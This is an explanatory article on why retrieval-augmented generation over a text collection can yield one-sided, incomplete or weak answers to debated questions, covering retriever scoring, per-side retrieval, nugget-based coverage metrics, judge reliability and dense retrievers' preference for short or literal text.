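# Why AI retrieval over a text collection can return one-sided or incomplete arguments

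## How does an AI system gather arguments from a text collection?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search step picks a few relevant passages from a text collection and a language model then writes an answer from them. The model can therefore use documents that are newer or more specialised than its training data, and readers can check the answer against the passages. Developers have applied RAG in medicine, finance, aviation safety and education (Yang, Dong and colleagues, *Factual Yet One-Sided*, 2026).

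One good passage is enough to answer many questions, such as what the corporate tax rate in the United States is. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the question of what small business owners think about the current tax policy. Texts disagree on the second question, and a good answer has to report the disagreement. Agrawal and colleagues argue that most RAG systems rest on the unexamined assumption that a question has one correct answer on which the search should converge. Of the 36 evaluation datasets they surveyed, one tests how well a system brings differing opinions together, and two more do so in part.

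An answer to a contested question can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out one side, make the same point three times, or give a weak argument where the collection holds a strong one. How this happens depends on the steps between the collection and the answer. One example question is "Should bottled water be banned?", from Touché 2020, a set of 49 debated questions that researchers use to test argument search.

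### What counts as an argument

An argument consists of a claim and one or more premises, which are reasons to accept or reject the claim. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* that a premise may be a statistic or an anecdote. "Ban bottled water" is only a claim, but adding "because the bottles end up in landfill" makes it an argument. Similarly, Stab, Daxenberger and colleagues (2018), in *ArgumenText*, count "It carries a risk of genetic defects" as an argument against cloning but exclude "Cloning should be permitted" because it gives no reason.

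Whether a passage counts as for or against depends on the question as well as on the passage. *Building an Argument Search Engine for the Web* (Wachsmuth, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the right to life, which is an argument for abolishing the death penalty and against reintroducing it. Software therefore needs the exact question before it can label passages as for or against.

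Search engines for arguments are older than the language-model systems that now write answers. Wachsmuth and colleagues built one of the first, args (today args.me), from 291,440 arguments on five debate portals, websites where people collect or exchange points on an issue. The engine ranked arguments with a variant of BM25, a standard formula for matching words, and could show the two sides in facing columns. The portals generally mark each contribution as for or against, so the engine didn't have to infer its side. The collection was noisy, because some users posted votes ("I'm FOR it!") or insults instead of arguments. It also depended heavily on a few sites. In a later release, the *args.me corpus* of Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues, a single portal supplies 338,620 of the 387,740 arguments, or 87%.

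ArgumenText, built by Stab and colleagues, searched about 400 million ordinary web pages instead. It found documents on a topic with BM25, then used one neural network to pick out the arguments and another to assign each argument a side. *PerspectroScope* (2019) lists both engines as forerunners, along with a Bing feature that showed two contrasting answers to a debated question. To test ArgumenText, three students compared its results on three topics with expert lists from the debate site ProCon.org. The full results contained 89% of the experts' arguments, but the first ten contained just over 40%, the first 50 contained 71% and the first 100 contained 79%. Close to half of all the results were useless because they gave no argument, made no sense or were listed on the wrong side.

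A person using a search engine can keep scrolling through the results, but a language model in a RAG system receives only the passages that the search step passes on, often about five.

### From the collection to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages, because whole documents are too long to compare precisely with a question or to pass on in large numbers. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) split one snapshot of the web into 906 million passages of 100 words each. Agrawal and colleagues used much longer passages of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with an overlap of 15%, so that a sentence at the end of one passage can appear again at the start of the next. A 100-word passage has room for about one argument, and a cut in the wrong place can separate a claim from its reason. A 4,000-token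 passage can hold a whole debate, along with everything else the document discusses.

Next, the system builds an index, a structure that makes searching fast. For BM25, the index records which passages contain each word. For a dense retriever, a neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar topics have embeddings that are close together. In Yang and colleagues' system, each embedding has 1,024 numbers.

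When the question arrives, the retriever gives every passage a score. BM25 adds up a contribution from each word of the question. In one common form, the contribution of a word is

rarity × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

where "rarity" is a weight that grows as fewer passages contain the word, f is the number of times it occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter; Thakur and colleagues set them to 0.9 and 0.4. For a passage of average length, one occurrence then earns 53% of the word's full weight, two earn 69% and ten earn 92%. "Bottled" is rare and counts for a lot, "should" for almost nothing. A passage that speaks only of plastic and taps gets a score of zero, however well it argues.

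A dense retriever turns the question into an embedding too, and compares it with those of the passages. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the passage's embedding p:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Yang and colleagues scale all embeddings to length 1 beforehand, so the denominator is 1 and the numerator equals the cosine. A passage about "plastic containers from the supermarket" can now score well without sharing a word with the question.

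Neither formula has a term for the side a passage takes or for whether it gives a reason. Both also score each passage without comparing it with the others on the list, so five versions of one argument can all score highly.

The system then sorts the passages and keeps the top k. Yang and colleagues retrieve 50, treat the first 20 as the main pool of candidates and pass five to the language model. Before this last step, many systems reorder the list with a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together. This usually improves relevance, but it optimizes only for relevance. As Yang and colleagues point out, every document on the final list may be highly relevant while the list as a whole covers one side of the issue.

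The system puts the surviving passages into the context, which is the text given to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues instructed the generator to write three to five sentences using only the retrieved documents and to tie each substantive claim to them. A generator that follows such instructions cannot make up for a poor search, because it must leave out any argument the search missed, even a better one about bottled water that may well have been in its training data.

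### Searching for each side separately

The simplest design runs one search and has the generator sort the results. *PerSphere* (2024) defines a task in which a system retrieves k documents for a question, then summarises two opposed claims and the perspectives belonging to each. If the search finds nothing for one of the claims, the generator has no source material for that side of the summary.

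A common alternative is to reserve places in the results for each side. The simplest way is to search for texts that support a ban on bottled water, then for texts that oppose it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested queries of this kind and found that retrievers often fail to respond to the word that distinguishes the two. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 write several viewpoints on a question and used each viewpoint as a search query. One query might state that a ban would cut plastic waste and another that it would restrict consumers. The system then takes the best result of each search in turn, then the second best of each, skipping any document it already has, and stops at five documents. Because it skips only repeats of the same document, two different documents that make the same argument can both stay.

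Yang and colleagues instead run a single search, then use a small classifier to label each result as for, against or neutral. The system keeps the two highest-ranked passages on each side and one neutral passage. If the first 20 results do not fill a quota, the system checks results down to rank 50.

Systems built for debate often use a separate language model to argue each side. *SAMVAD* (2025), a simulation of judicial deliberation in India, has one model act for the prosecution and one for the defence, and each searches a legal collection for statutes and precedents that support its side. In *InspireDebate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two models argue opposite sides and search the web for evidence, using keywords from the topic and from any arguments the opponent has made. The system in *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) argues only the side it is given, but it plans the text as a series of subtopics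 and writes search queries for those that need evidence. Hu contrasts this with the usual method, which searches once for the whole proposition and uses the same set of documents for the entire text.

All these designs make a side's passages more likely to be included in the context. However, a quota of two passages per side does not guarantee two arguments, because both passages may contain the same argument.

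### An example with ten passages

Suppose a collection holds six arguments about banning bottled water, three for (P1 to P3) and three against (C1 to C3), spread over ten passages. Each passage has an invented score for its cosine similarity to the question.

| Rank | Score | Passage, in brief | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | Bottled water should be banned because the bottles fill up landfills | P1 |
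| 2 | 0.80 | A ban on bottled water would cut plastic waste | P1 again |
| 3 | 0.79 | "I agree, ban it" | none |
| 4 | 0.77 | Bottling and trucking water burns fuel that tap water does not need | P2 |
| 5 | 0.74 | A ban on bottled water takes away a choice that adults should make for themselves | C1 |
| 6 | 0.73 | Empty water bottles pile up faster than cities can clear them | P1 again |
| 7 | 0.70 | Shoppers, not politicians, should decide whether to buy bottled water | C1 again |
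| 8 | 0.66 | Without bottled water on the shelf, people buy sugary drinks | C2 |
| 9 | 0.61 | Bottling plants drain the wells of nearby towns | P3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | When the mains fail or old pipes leach lead, families need a sealed supply | C3 |

With k = 5, the generator receives P1 twice, a remark that contains no argument, P2 and C1, so it gets only three of the six arguments. Real retrievers can also rank such remarks highly. Thakur and colleagues found that one retriever's top result for a question about privatising social security had the right title, but its entire text was the word "Pass".

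C3 is the strongest objection because it describes people whom a ban could leave without safe drinking water, but it ranks last. The passage does not contain "bottled", "water" or "banned", so BM25 would give it a score of zero, and its embedding is the furthest from the question. The system would include C3 only at k = 10, which means passing on the whole collection.

A quota for each side does not necessarily help. If the system takes the two highest-scoring passages on each side, it picks P1, P1, C1 and C1. The context is balanced, but it contains only two distinct arguments, while the plain top five contained three.

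### Three faults and three failures

An answer can have three separate faults. It is one-sided if it omits a side or barely mentions it. It is incomplete if it lacks distinct arguments in the collection, even when both sides appear. It is weak if it presents a poor argument for a side when the collection holds a better one. In the example, an answer that faithfully reports the top five passages is incomplete because it lacks C2, C3 and P3. Its case against a ban is also weak because it rests on C1 alone. At k = 4, the answer would also be one-sided because it would include no objection to a ban.

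These faults describe the answer and do not reveal where in the pipeline an argument disappeared. In a selection failure, the collection holds the argument but the system picks other passages. In a truncation failure, the system finds the right document but cuts off or drops the part with the argument. C3 might stand in the last paragraph of a long article on city plumbing, for instance, of which only the opening reaches the generator. In a coverage failure, each of the chosen passages is relevant, but together they leave out arguments or a whole side. (An argument that no document in the collection makes is a different problem, and no improvement to the search will solve it.)

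Selection and coverage failures are easy to confuse because both leave a passage below the cut. If the repeats and the empty remark are removed from the example, the five best remaining passages are P1, P2, C1, C2 and P3. C2 and P3 were therefore left out only because the set contained the same argument twice and a passage with no argument. That was a coverage failure, and comparing the passages with one another fixes most of it. C3 is still missing because of a selection failure. Its score is too low even when every other argument takes up a single place, so the system will reach it only with a different query, a different scoring method or a longer list.

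## How can one tell that an argument is missing?

An answer alone doesn't show which arguments are missing. An evaluator has to compare the answer, or the passages it is based on, with a list of the points that a complete answer should contain. Researchers call each of these points a nugget. In the bottled-water example, the nuggets are the six arguments P1 to P3 and C1 to C3.

Nugget lists come from research on question answering and summarisation. In *CoverageBench*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) trace them to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to the pyramid method for grading summaries. The pyramid method gives more weight to nuggets that more human writers included in their summaries. The measures below weight all nuggets equally.

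### Scoring a list of passages

Subtopic recall is the number of distinct nuggets in the top k passages divided by the number of nuggets on the list. In the example, the top five passages (P1, P1 again, no argument, P2 and C1) contain three of the six nuggets, so subtopic recall is 0.5.

MRecall is stricter because it gives no partial credit. Chen and Choi took it from earlier work on questions with several correct answers. It equals 1 if the top k passages contain every perspective on the list, or any k of them if the list has more than k, and 0 otherwise. Most of Chen and Choi's lists have two entries, one for each side of the question. With such a list, the example scores 1 because P1 supports a ban and C1 opposes it, even though the passages miss half the arguments. If the list had the six arguments as entries instead, the top five passages would have to contain five of them, and the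 score would be 0 because they contain only three.

The third measure, α-nDCG, also takes account of repetition and rank. A passage earns (1 − α)^r for each nugget it contains, where r is the number of higher-ranked passages that contain the same nugget. With α = 0.5, the first passage to make an argument earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The measure then divides each passage's gain by log₂(1 + rank), so that lower places count for less. For the top five this gives

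1/log₂2 + 0.5/log₂3 + 0/log₂4 + 1/log₂5 + 1/log₂6 = 1 + 0.32 + 0 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 2.13

Five passages that each make a new argument would get the highest possible total, 2.95. Dividing 2.13 by 2.95 gives an α-nDCG of about 0.72.

Plain nDCG, the standard measure of relevance, works the same way but gives full credit to repeats. The table compares the measures on the original top five and on three variations, the last of which is imaginary.

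| Five passages | Subtopic recall | MRecall by side | α-nDCG | Plain nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P1, none, P2, C1 (the top five) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| P1, P2, C1, P1, none (the same passages, reordered) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| P1, P2, C1, C2, P3 (repeats and the empty remark removed) | 0.83 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P1 five times | 0.17 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Plain nDCG is useless for finding gaps, since five copies of one argument get a perfect score. The same list's α-nDCG of 0.52 also seems high, but that number is not the share of arguments found. In the third row, α-nDCG reaches 1.00 although C3 is missing, because five one-argument passages cannot cover six arguments and the measure compares the list only with the best possible list of five. Subtopic recall is the only measure in the table that reflects the loss of C3. However, it weights all arguments equally, so it doesn't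 show whether the missing argument was the best one.

### Scoring the answer

The finished text can be checked the same way. Nugget coverage is the share of the listed nuggets that the answer contains, but evaluators count nuggets differently. Auto-ARGUE, an automatic evaluator, counts a nugget only if the answer cites a document that contains it. The evaluator described in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) scores coverage and citations separately. If an answer makes a listed argument but cites the wrong document for it, only the second evaluator counts the argument as covered.

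Two other measures are based on which sides are represented and don't need a list of arguments. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited commercial search assistants using a one-sided answer rate. A language model splits each answer into statements and labels each one as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. The rate is the percentage of answers that don't include both an agreeing and a disagreeing statement. The paper treats a rate below 20% as acceptable and one of 40% or more as a problem.

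An answer can pass with one sentence of objection after twenty of support, but the wording of the questions makes passing harder. The 168 debate questions come from ProCon.org, and many lean one way, like "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A system that responds only with reasons why it can't has arguably done what the user asked. A high rate of one-sided answers to such questions therefore reflects both failure to find the other side and acceptance of the question's premise.

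Yang and colleagues use a stance score to describe a whole set of answers. A language model labels each answer +1 if it supports the proposition, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it opposes it, and the score is the mean. They leave out refusals, answers that a content filter blocked and outputs that the software could not parse. Suppose a system supports the proposition in 50 answers and refuses 50 other questions. Its score is +1. Counting each refusal as 0 would halve the score and make the system look more balanced than its answers are.

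A score near zero is harder to interpret. A system that gives 50 entirely supportive answers and 50 entirely hostile ones scores 0, and so does one that weighs both sides in every answer. The score can reveal a consistent lean across many questions, such as one that an attacker has planted, but it can't show that any single answer is complete.

### Why a faithful answer can still leave out a side

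Developers often check RAG systems with measures that need no list of nuggets. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed three of them, all of which a language model can compute without a reference answer:

- Faithfulness is the number of statements in the answer that the retrieved passages support, divided by the number of all its statements.
- Answer relevance is the average cosine similarity between the user's question and several questions that a model writes after reading only the answer.
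- Context relevance is the share of sentences in the retrieved passages that help to answer the question.

The answer "Bottled water should be banned because the bottles fill up landfills and trucking them burns fuel" has a faithfulness of 1, because the passages support both reasons. A model that guesses the question from this answer will produce something like "Why should bottled water be banned?", which is very close to the real question. If each of the top five passages is one sentence, context relevance is 4/5, because "I agree, ban it" doesn't help answer the question. Replacing that remark with a third passage on landfills would raise the score to 5/5 without adding an argument.

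Es and colleagues intended answer relevance to penalise incomplete answers. To test it, they took 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events, had ChatGPT write a question about each, and asked it for one ordinary answer and one deliberately incomplete one. In 78% of pairs, the measure gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators preferred. (Agreement was 95% for faithfulness and 70% for context relevance.) But these were factual questions that the page's introduction fully answered. On a debated question, a model can sometimes reconstruct the question from an answer that covers only half of the debate.

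An answer can cover the arguments better without being better supported by its sources. On a collection without planted documents, Yang and colleagues compared answers written from the top five passages with answers written from a set balanced by side, using an added instruction to weigh both sides. GPT-5.4 rated the answers on five-point scales. The average rating for argument coverage rose from 4.00 to 4.51, but support from the sources stayed at about 4.8, so checking source support alone would not have revealed the difference.

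Newer toolkits add measures that use a reference answer. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, stores one with each question and computes context recall alongside faithfulness and answer relevance. Context recall can expose a missing objection if the person or model that wrote the reference answer included it.

### Do fuller search results lead to fuller answers?

Scoring passages takes much less work than generating and grading answers, because evaluators can reuse the same labels for every retriever. But passage scores are a useful substitute only if they predict what the answers will contain. Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using two text collections and one video collection, in *Beyond Relevance: On the Relationship Between Retrieval and RAG Information Coverage*.

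The text experiments used 15 retrieval setups, made from five retrievers, each used alone and with each of two rerankers. These setups were connected to four pipelines that write reports. The first searches once, the second adds two queries, the third generates ten queries, and the fourth searches repeatedly, checking for gaps after each round. The TREC NeuCLIR 2024 set has 19 detailed requests for reports, to be answered from news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The TREC RAG 2024 set has 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to the success of a business. The best combination of retriever and pipeline reached an average nugget coverage of only about 66%.

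The table shows the correlations between the score of the search results and the nugget coverage of the answers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. "Per question" compares the results for each question separately, while "per system" first averages each retrieval setup's results over all questions. Samuel, Martin and colleagues ran the repeated-search pipeline only on NeuCLIR because of its cost.

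| Collection and pipeline | α-nDCG, per question | Relevance nDCG, per question | α-nDCG, per system | Relevance nDCG, per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| NeuCLIR, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NeuCLIR, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| NeuCLIR, repeated search | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| RAG 2024, one query | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
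| RAG 2024, three queries | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| RAG 2024, ten queries | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

For individual questions, coverage of the search results is a better predictor than relevance in every row. On the detailed NeuCLIR requests, relevance predicts almost nothing. But even the highest correlation for coverage, 0.56, explains only about 31% of the variation between answers.

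The per-system figures only partly support Samuel, Martin and colleagues' conclusion that coverage measures clearly outperform relevance on NeuCLIR. Relevance does as well or slightly better for the two simplest pipelines there, and for all three on RAG 2024. A probable reason is that strong retrievers tend to be good at both, so averages hardly separate the two qualities. Each correlation also rests on only 15 setups, so a value below about 0.5 can easily arise by chance.

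On video, better retrieval scores did not go with better coverage. Across ten retrieval setups feeding the same pipeline, α-nDCG correlated at 0.65 with the factual accuracy of the resulting articles but at −0.58 with their coverage. Samuel, Martin and colleagues attribute this to the topics, which were major events from 2015 to 2023 that were almost certainly in the model's training data, so it could describe them without relying on the search results. Coverage also ranged only from 87% to 91%, so there was little variation for differences in retrieval to explain.

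A correlation could arise because some questions are easy, with nuggets that many documents contain and any answer would mention. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) rules this out with a controlled comparison that kept the questions, candidate documents and generator the same and changed only how the system chose its ten documents. One version used the evaluators' answer key to choose documents that covered as many nuggets as possible. Its documents contained 89% of the nuggets, against 80% for the paper's proposed method, which has to estimate what each document covers. Yet its answers contained 25% of the nuggets, against 27% for the proposed method, a difference well within chance.

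Tu and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of nuggets in the context that reach the answer. It was 28% with the answer key and 33% with the estimates. Their generator was a small model with 7 billion parameters, writing about twelve sentences, and a stronger model allowed a longer answer might well include more. Still, high coverage in the search results guarantees only that the generator had the arguments available, so an evaluator also has to check the answer itself for missing arguments.

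### Who decides which arguments ought to be there?

Nugget lists take a lot of work to make, so Samuel, Yates and colleagues adapted seven existing datasets into one benchmark, CoverageBench. It has 334 questions, and its datasets differ in what counts as a nugget and in who decided which documents contain each one.

| Dataset | Questions | Nuggets per question (average) | What a nugget is | Who linked nuggets to documents |
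|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR 2024 | 19 | 14.9 | A question and answer from human assessors | Human assessors |
| RAG 2024 | 56 | 13.9 | A claim from human assessors | Language model |
| RAGTIME 2025 | 34 | 15.6 | A question and answer from human assessors | Language model |
| CAsT 2020 | 25 | 6.1 | A follow-up question in a conversation | People, with additions by a language model |
| Fair Ranking 2022 | 50 | 29.7 | A world region or level of popularity | Existing labels on the documents |
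| CRUX-MultiNews | 100 | 14.2 | A question generated from a human summary | Language model |
| CRUX-DUC04 | 50 | 7.8 | A question generated from a human summary | Language model |

The benchmark can detect losses that relevance scores miss. On NeuCLIR, adding a reranker to a dense retriever left plain nDCG unchanged at 0.82 but cut subtopic recall from 0.84 to 0.79. The top 20 documents after reranking were just as relevant but covered fewer subtopics. However, none of the benchmark's seven datasets consists of arguments for and against a proposition, so a system could do well on all of them and still give only one side of a debate.

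Chen and Choi's benchmark, BERDS, consists of 3,208 debated questions, with an average of only 2.3 perspectives each. GPT-4 wrote most of these perspectives, starting from debate sites, opposing arguments and survey questions. When Chen and Choi checked 60 examples by hand, they found minor errors in two. They warn that the perspectives may not be exhaustive, and suggest that later work could list the reasons behind each position. BERDS can therefore help detect a missing side, but it can rarely help detect a missing argument.

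The omissions a list can reveal also depend on how it was compiled. The assessors for NeuCLIR and RAGTIME drew their nuggets from a pool of documents that the competing systems had found, so an argument that every system missed would not be counted as missing. If the bottled-water list were compiled from the top five passages, it would contain P1, P2 and C1, and subtopic recall would be 3/3. A pool of the first eight passages would add C2 and lower the score to 3/4. C3 would enter the list only if some system contributing to the pool had retrieved the passage at rank 10.

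The same limit applies to Yang and colleagues' ratings of argument coverage. The raters looked for relevant arguments in the passages behind the two answers being compared, so an argument missing from both sets could not lower either score. A summary used as a source includes only the arguments its writer chose to keep, and a language model may overlook unusual ones. Lists by outside experts, like the ProCon.org lists that Stab and colleagues used to test ArgumenText, do not depend on the search systems, but they may still omit an argument or include one that does not appear in the collection.

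Checking a wider pool of results can help show why a perspective is missing. Chen and Choi combined the top 100 results of several retrievers for each collection and checked whether the missing perspectives were among them. If a perspective appears in this pool, the collection contains it and the system failed to select it. Otherwise, the collection may lack it, or every retriever may have missed it.

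A system answering a new question has no list of the arguments its answer should include. Tu and colleagues had a language model write ten subquestions for each question and a second model estimate which documents answer which subquestions. The system can then count how many of the ten it has covered, but it can't detect a missing argument that falls outside all ten.

### How reliable are the judges?

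Even with a perfect list of arguments, someone has to judge whether a passage makes a given argument in different words. In Chen and Choi's study, two people independently judged 176 pairs of a passage and a perspective. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Careful readers therefore disagreed quite often.

The automatic judge in BERDS is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4. Chen and Choi compared it with human labels on 542 pairs using F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive decisions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). The judge's F1 was 62, against 66 for a second human. This is close to human performance, but humans are themselves inconsistent on this task.

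The published figures imply that the judge finds about 60% of the perspectives that the human annotators marked, and reports a perspective in about 7% of passages that lack it. These errors add up over a list of passages. If they are independent, the judge has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of wrongly reporting a side at least once in five passages that all lack it. Passing or failing the test on a single question is therefore weak evidence. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the random error, but not any bias that the judge has.

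The checks on other judges vary in how much they establish:

- For TREC RAG 2024, Samuel, Yates and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B decide which documents contain which nuggets. Treating a document as relevant if it contained any nugget, they compared the result with human relevance labels and found a precision of 69% and a recall of 90%. This is an indirect check, because the people had judged whether a document was relevant and not whether it contained a particular nugget.
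- For RAGTIME, the same model found 72% of the links that human annotations implied. Samuel, Yates and colleagues then read 60 of the links it had rejected and found that only 17 were real. If that sample is typical, true recall is nearer 90%.
- In DeepTRACE, the language model's scores correlated with human ones at 0.72 for how confident an answer sounds and 0.62 for whether a source supports a statement, with 100 items each. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no such figure for the sorting into agreeing and disagreeing statements, on which the one-sided answer rate depends.
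- Yang and colleagues' judge of stance matched the reference label on 45 of 50 answers, a kappa of 0.85. A model had proposed those labels before one of the researchers reviewed them, which may have raised the agreement.

A judge can also correctly identify the fuller answer but misjudge how much fuller it is. Two people and GPT-5.4 rated argument coverage in 49 of Yang and colleagues' pairs on a five-point scale. All three rated the balanced version higher on average, but the people put the gain at 0.35 and 0.43 points, while GPT-5.4 put it at 0.74.

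## Why does search return similar text rather than a good argument?

A retriever doesn't score a passage higher for giving reasons, and reasons can even lower the score. The claim in an argument tends to repeat the question, as "Bottled water should be banned" nearly repeats "Should bottled water be banned?" The reasons bring in other subjects, such as landfills, sugary drinks or lead in old pipes, so adding them often makes the text match the question less closely even though it improves the argument.

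A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a dense retriever forms the embedding of a passage by averaging the embeddings of its n sentences, each of length 1. One sentence points in exactly the same direction as the question, and the others are at right angles to the question and to one another. The cosine between the question and the passage is then

1/√n

The claim alone scores 1. Adding three sentences lowers the score to 0.5, and adding eight lowers it to 0.33. The drop is usually smaller in practice, because real reasons relate to the question and real retrievers combine words in more complicated ways. Still, a claim can score higher alone than with its reasons attached.

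### Short posts at the top of the results

Touché 2020 is useful for studying this effect because its 382,545 debate posts include both long arguments and one-word replies. Each post has a title that states a conclusion and a body that is supposed to argue for it. Thakur and colleagues investigated why BM25 outperformed neural retrievers on this collection, even though they outperformed it on most others.

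They compared BM25 with five neural retrievers on the 49 questions. TAS-B, Contriever and DRAGON+ are dense retrievers with one embedding per text. CITADEL+ keeps several embeddings per text, and SPLADEv2 uses a neural network that assigns each word a weight.

DRAGON+ ranked the "Pass" post first for the question about privatising social security. The top result from both SPLADEv2 and Contriever was a post from the same debate that merely thanked the opponent, and the top result from TAS-B was a post that argued only that social security is in crisis. All these posts had titles that closely matched the question. The top results from BM25 and CITADEL+ had similar titles but contained real arguments.

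Thakur and colleagues measured how often results were both non-relevant and shorter than 20 words. The table gives these rates, followed by each retriever's nDCG for its first ten results at three stages of the study.

| Retriever | Short and non-relevant, first result | Short and non-relevant, top ten | nDCG, original data | nDCG, cleaned data | nDCG, cleaned data with new judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
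| BM25 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 22.4% | 14.6% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 40.8% | 26.5% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 55.1% | 35.9% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 59.2% | 51.6% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

On the original data, the retrievers that returned the shortest posts also had the lowest scores, without exception. BM25's top ten posts averaged more than 600 words each, while those of the neural retrievers averaged fewer than 350.

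The BM25 formula helps explain the difference. When title and body are indexed together, a seven-word post that uses "privatized" once gets 65% of the maximum score for that word. A 600-word post that uses it ten times gets 89%, despite the penalty for being longer than the average post, which has about 294 words. BM25 therefore gives higher scores to posts that repeat the question's words, and on a debate site those posts usually contain arguments.

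This is a lucky side effect, since BM25 can't detect reasons either. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the human-judged posts with GPT-3.5 summaries, DRAGON+ and CITADEL+ scored higher but BM25 scored lower, probably because the summaries used fewer of the question's words.

### The length rule

Thakur and colleagues also tested the retrievers against a rule known as LNC2, under which joining several copies of a document end to end should not lower its score. They used 250 pairs of a question and a document, with up to four copies of the document. BM25 satisfied the rule in 99.6% of cases, CITADEL+ in 75%, SPLADEv2 in 61%, and the three dense retrievers in only 35% to 42%.

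BM25's compliance follows from its formula. Doubling a document doubles both f, the number of times a word occurs, and L, the document's length. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by two then gives

f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b)/2 + k₁ × b × L/A)

The smaller denominator raises the score. For one occurrence of the word in a document of average length, the score rises from 53% to 61% of the word's weight. But a dense retriever fits every text into an embedding of the same size, and nothing in its design prevents the score from dropping when the text grows.

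The LNC2 rule is artificial, though, because people don't post the same argument four times in one text. Thakur and colleagues also compared real documents, using a rule that favours the shorter of two texts if both contain the question's words equally often. BM25's rankings followed that rule in only 38% of cases, less often than those of any neural retriever. Dense retrievers break LNC2 because of how they handle length, but those violations alone can't explain BM25's lead.

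### Was the comparison fair to neural retrievers?

The collection may be partly to blame, since about a fifth of its posts are too short to argue anything. Thakur and colleagues removed all titles and every post with a body of fewer than 20 words, which left 303,732 posts. Every retriever improved, and TAS-B's score nearly doubled, but BM25 still scored highest.

Missing judgements are a more serious problem. The original assessors judged only 2,214 posts, drawn from the top five results of 12 systems, most of which used word matching. Standard scoring treats every unjudged post as non-relevant. In the original data, 62% of BM25's top ten results and 78% of TAS-B's were unjudged. A neural retriever could therefore find a good argument that the older systems had missed, and its score would not improve.

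This happened often. Annotators with debating experience judged another 1,064 posts from the cleaned collection and found about 78% of them relevant. All the scores then rose sharply, as the last column of the table shows. DRAGON+ moved from fourth place to second, and BM25 led the best neural retriever by 0.067.

Unjudged posts also counted as non-relevant in the rates for short posts, and the new judgements did not cover posts removed in cleaning. But assessors had earlier judged 429 of the removed posts and found 89% non-relevant. If the unjudged posts were similar, TAS-B would still have ranked a short, non-relevant post first for more than half of the queries.

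The size of BM25's lead is less certain because it was measured on 49 questions and the annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31). Thakur and colleagues also did not test rerankers, which might well move "Pass" down the list. But a reranker can't add an argument that the retriever failed to find.

### Preferences for short, early, literal and repetitive text

Debate posts differ in many ways, so Touché cannot show whether a post scores highly because it is short or because its title repeats the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, and wrote questions that a single sentence in the article answers. For each question, they made two versions of a document that differed in only one property and compared their scores. Each test had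 250 questions.

| Property | Version that scores higher | Version that scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The answer comes first | The answer comes last |
| Literal match | The text uses the question's form of a name ("Seyhun") | The text uses another form ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Repetition | Two further sentences mention the name | Two further sentences do not mention it |

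Both versions always contain the answer, so an ideal retriever would give them similar scores. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the gap with a paired t-statistic,

t = average difference in score / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

where n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a value above 1.97 would rarely arise by chance. In the test of literal matching, the six dense retrievers had values between 13 and 17. The effects of length and position were also strong, and that of repetition was weaker.

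A separate test compared documents that contained the answer with documents that did not. Most retrievers scored the documents with the answer higher, but superficial features often affected scores more. One version of Contriever, trained without labelled examples, scored the documents without the answer higher.

A large t-value shows that a preference is consistent, but not how far it lowers a document in the results. Fayyaz and colleagues' preliminary look at 60 ordinary search failures gives some idea of the effect. They linked 33 to long documents, 11 to literal matching, six to repetition and only two to position, and some failures had more than one cause.

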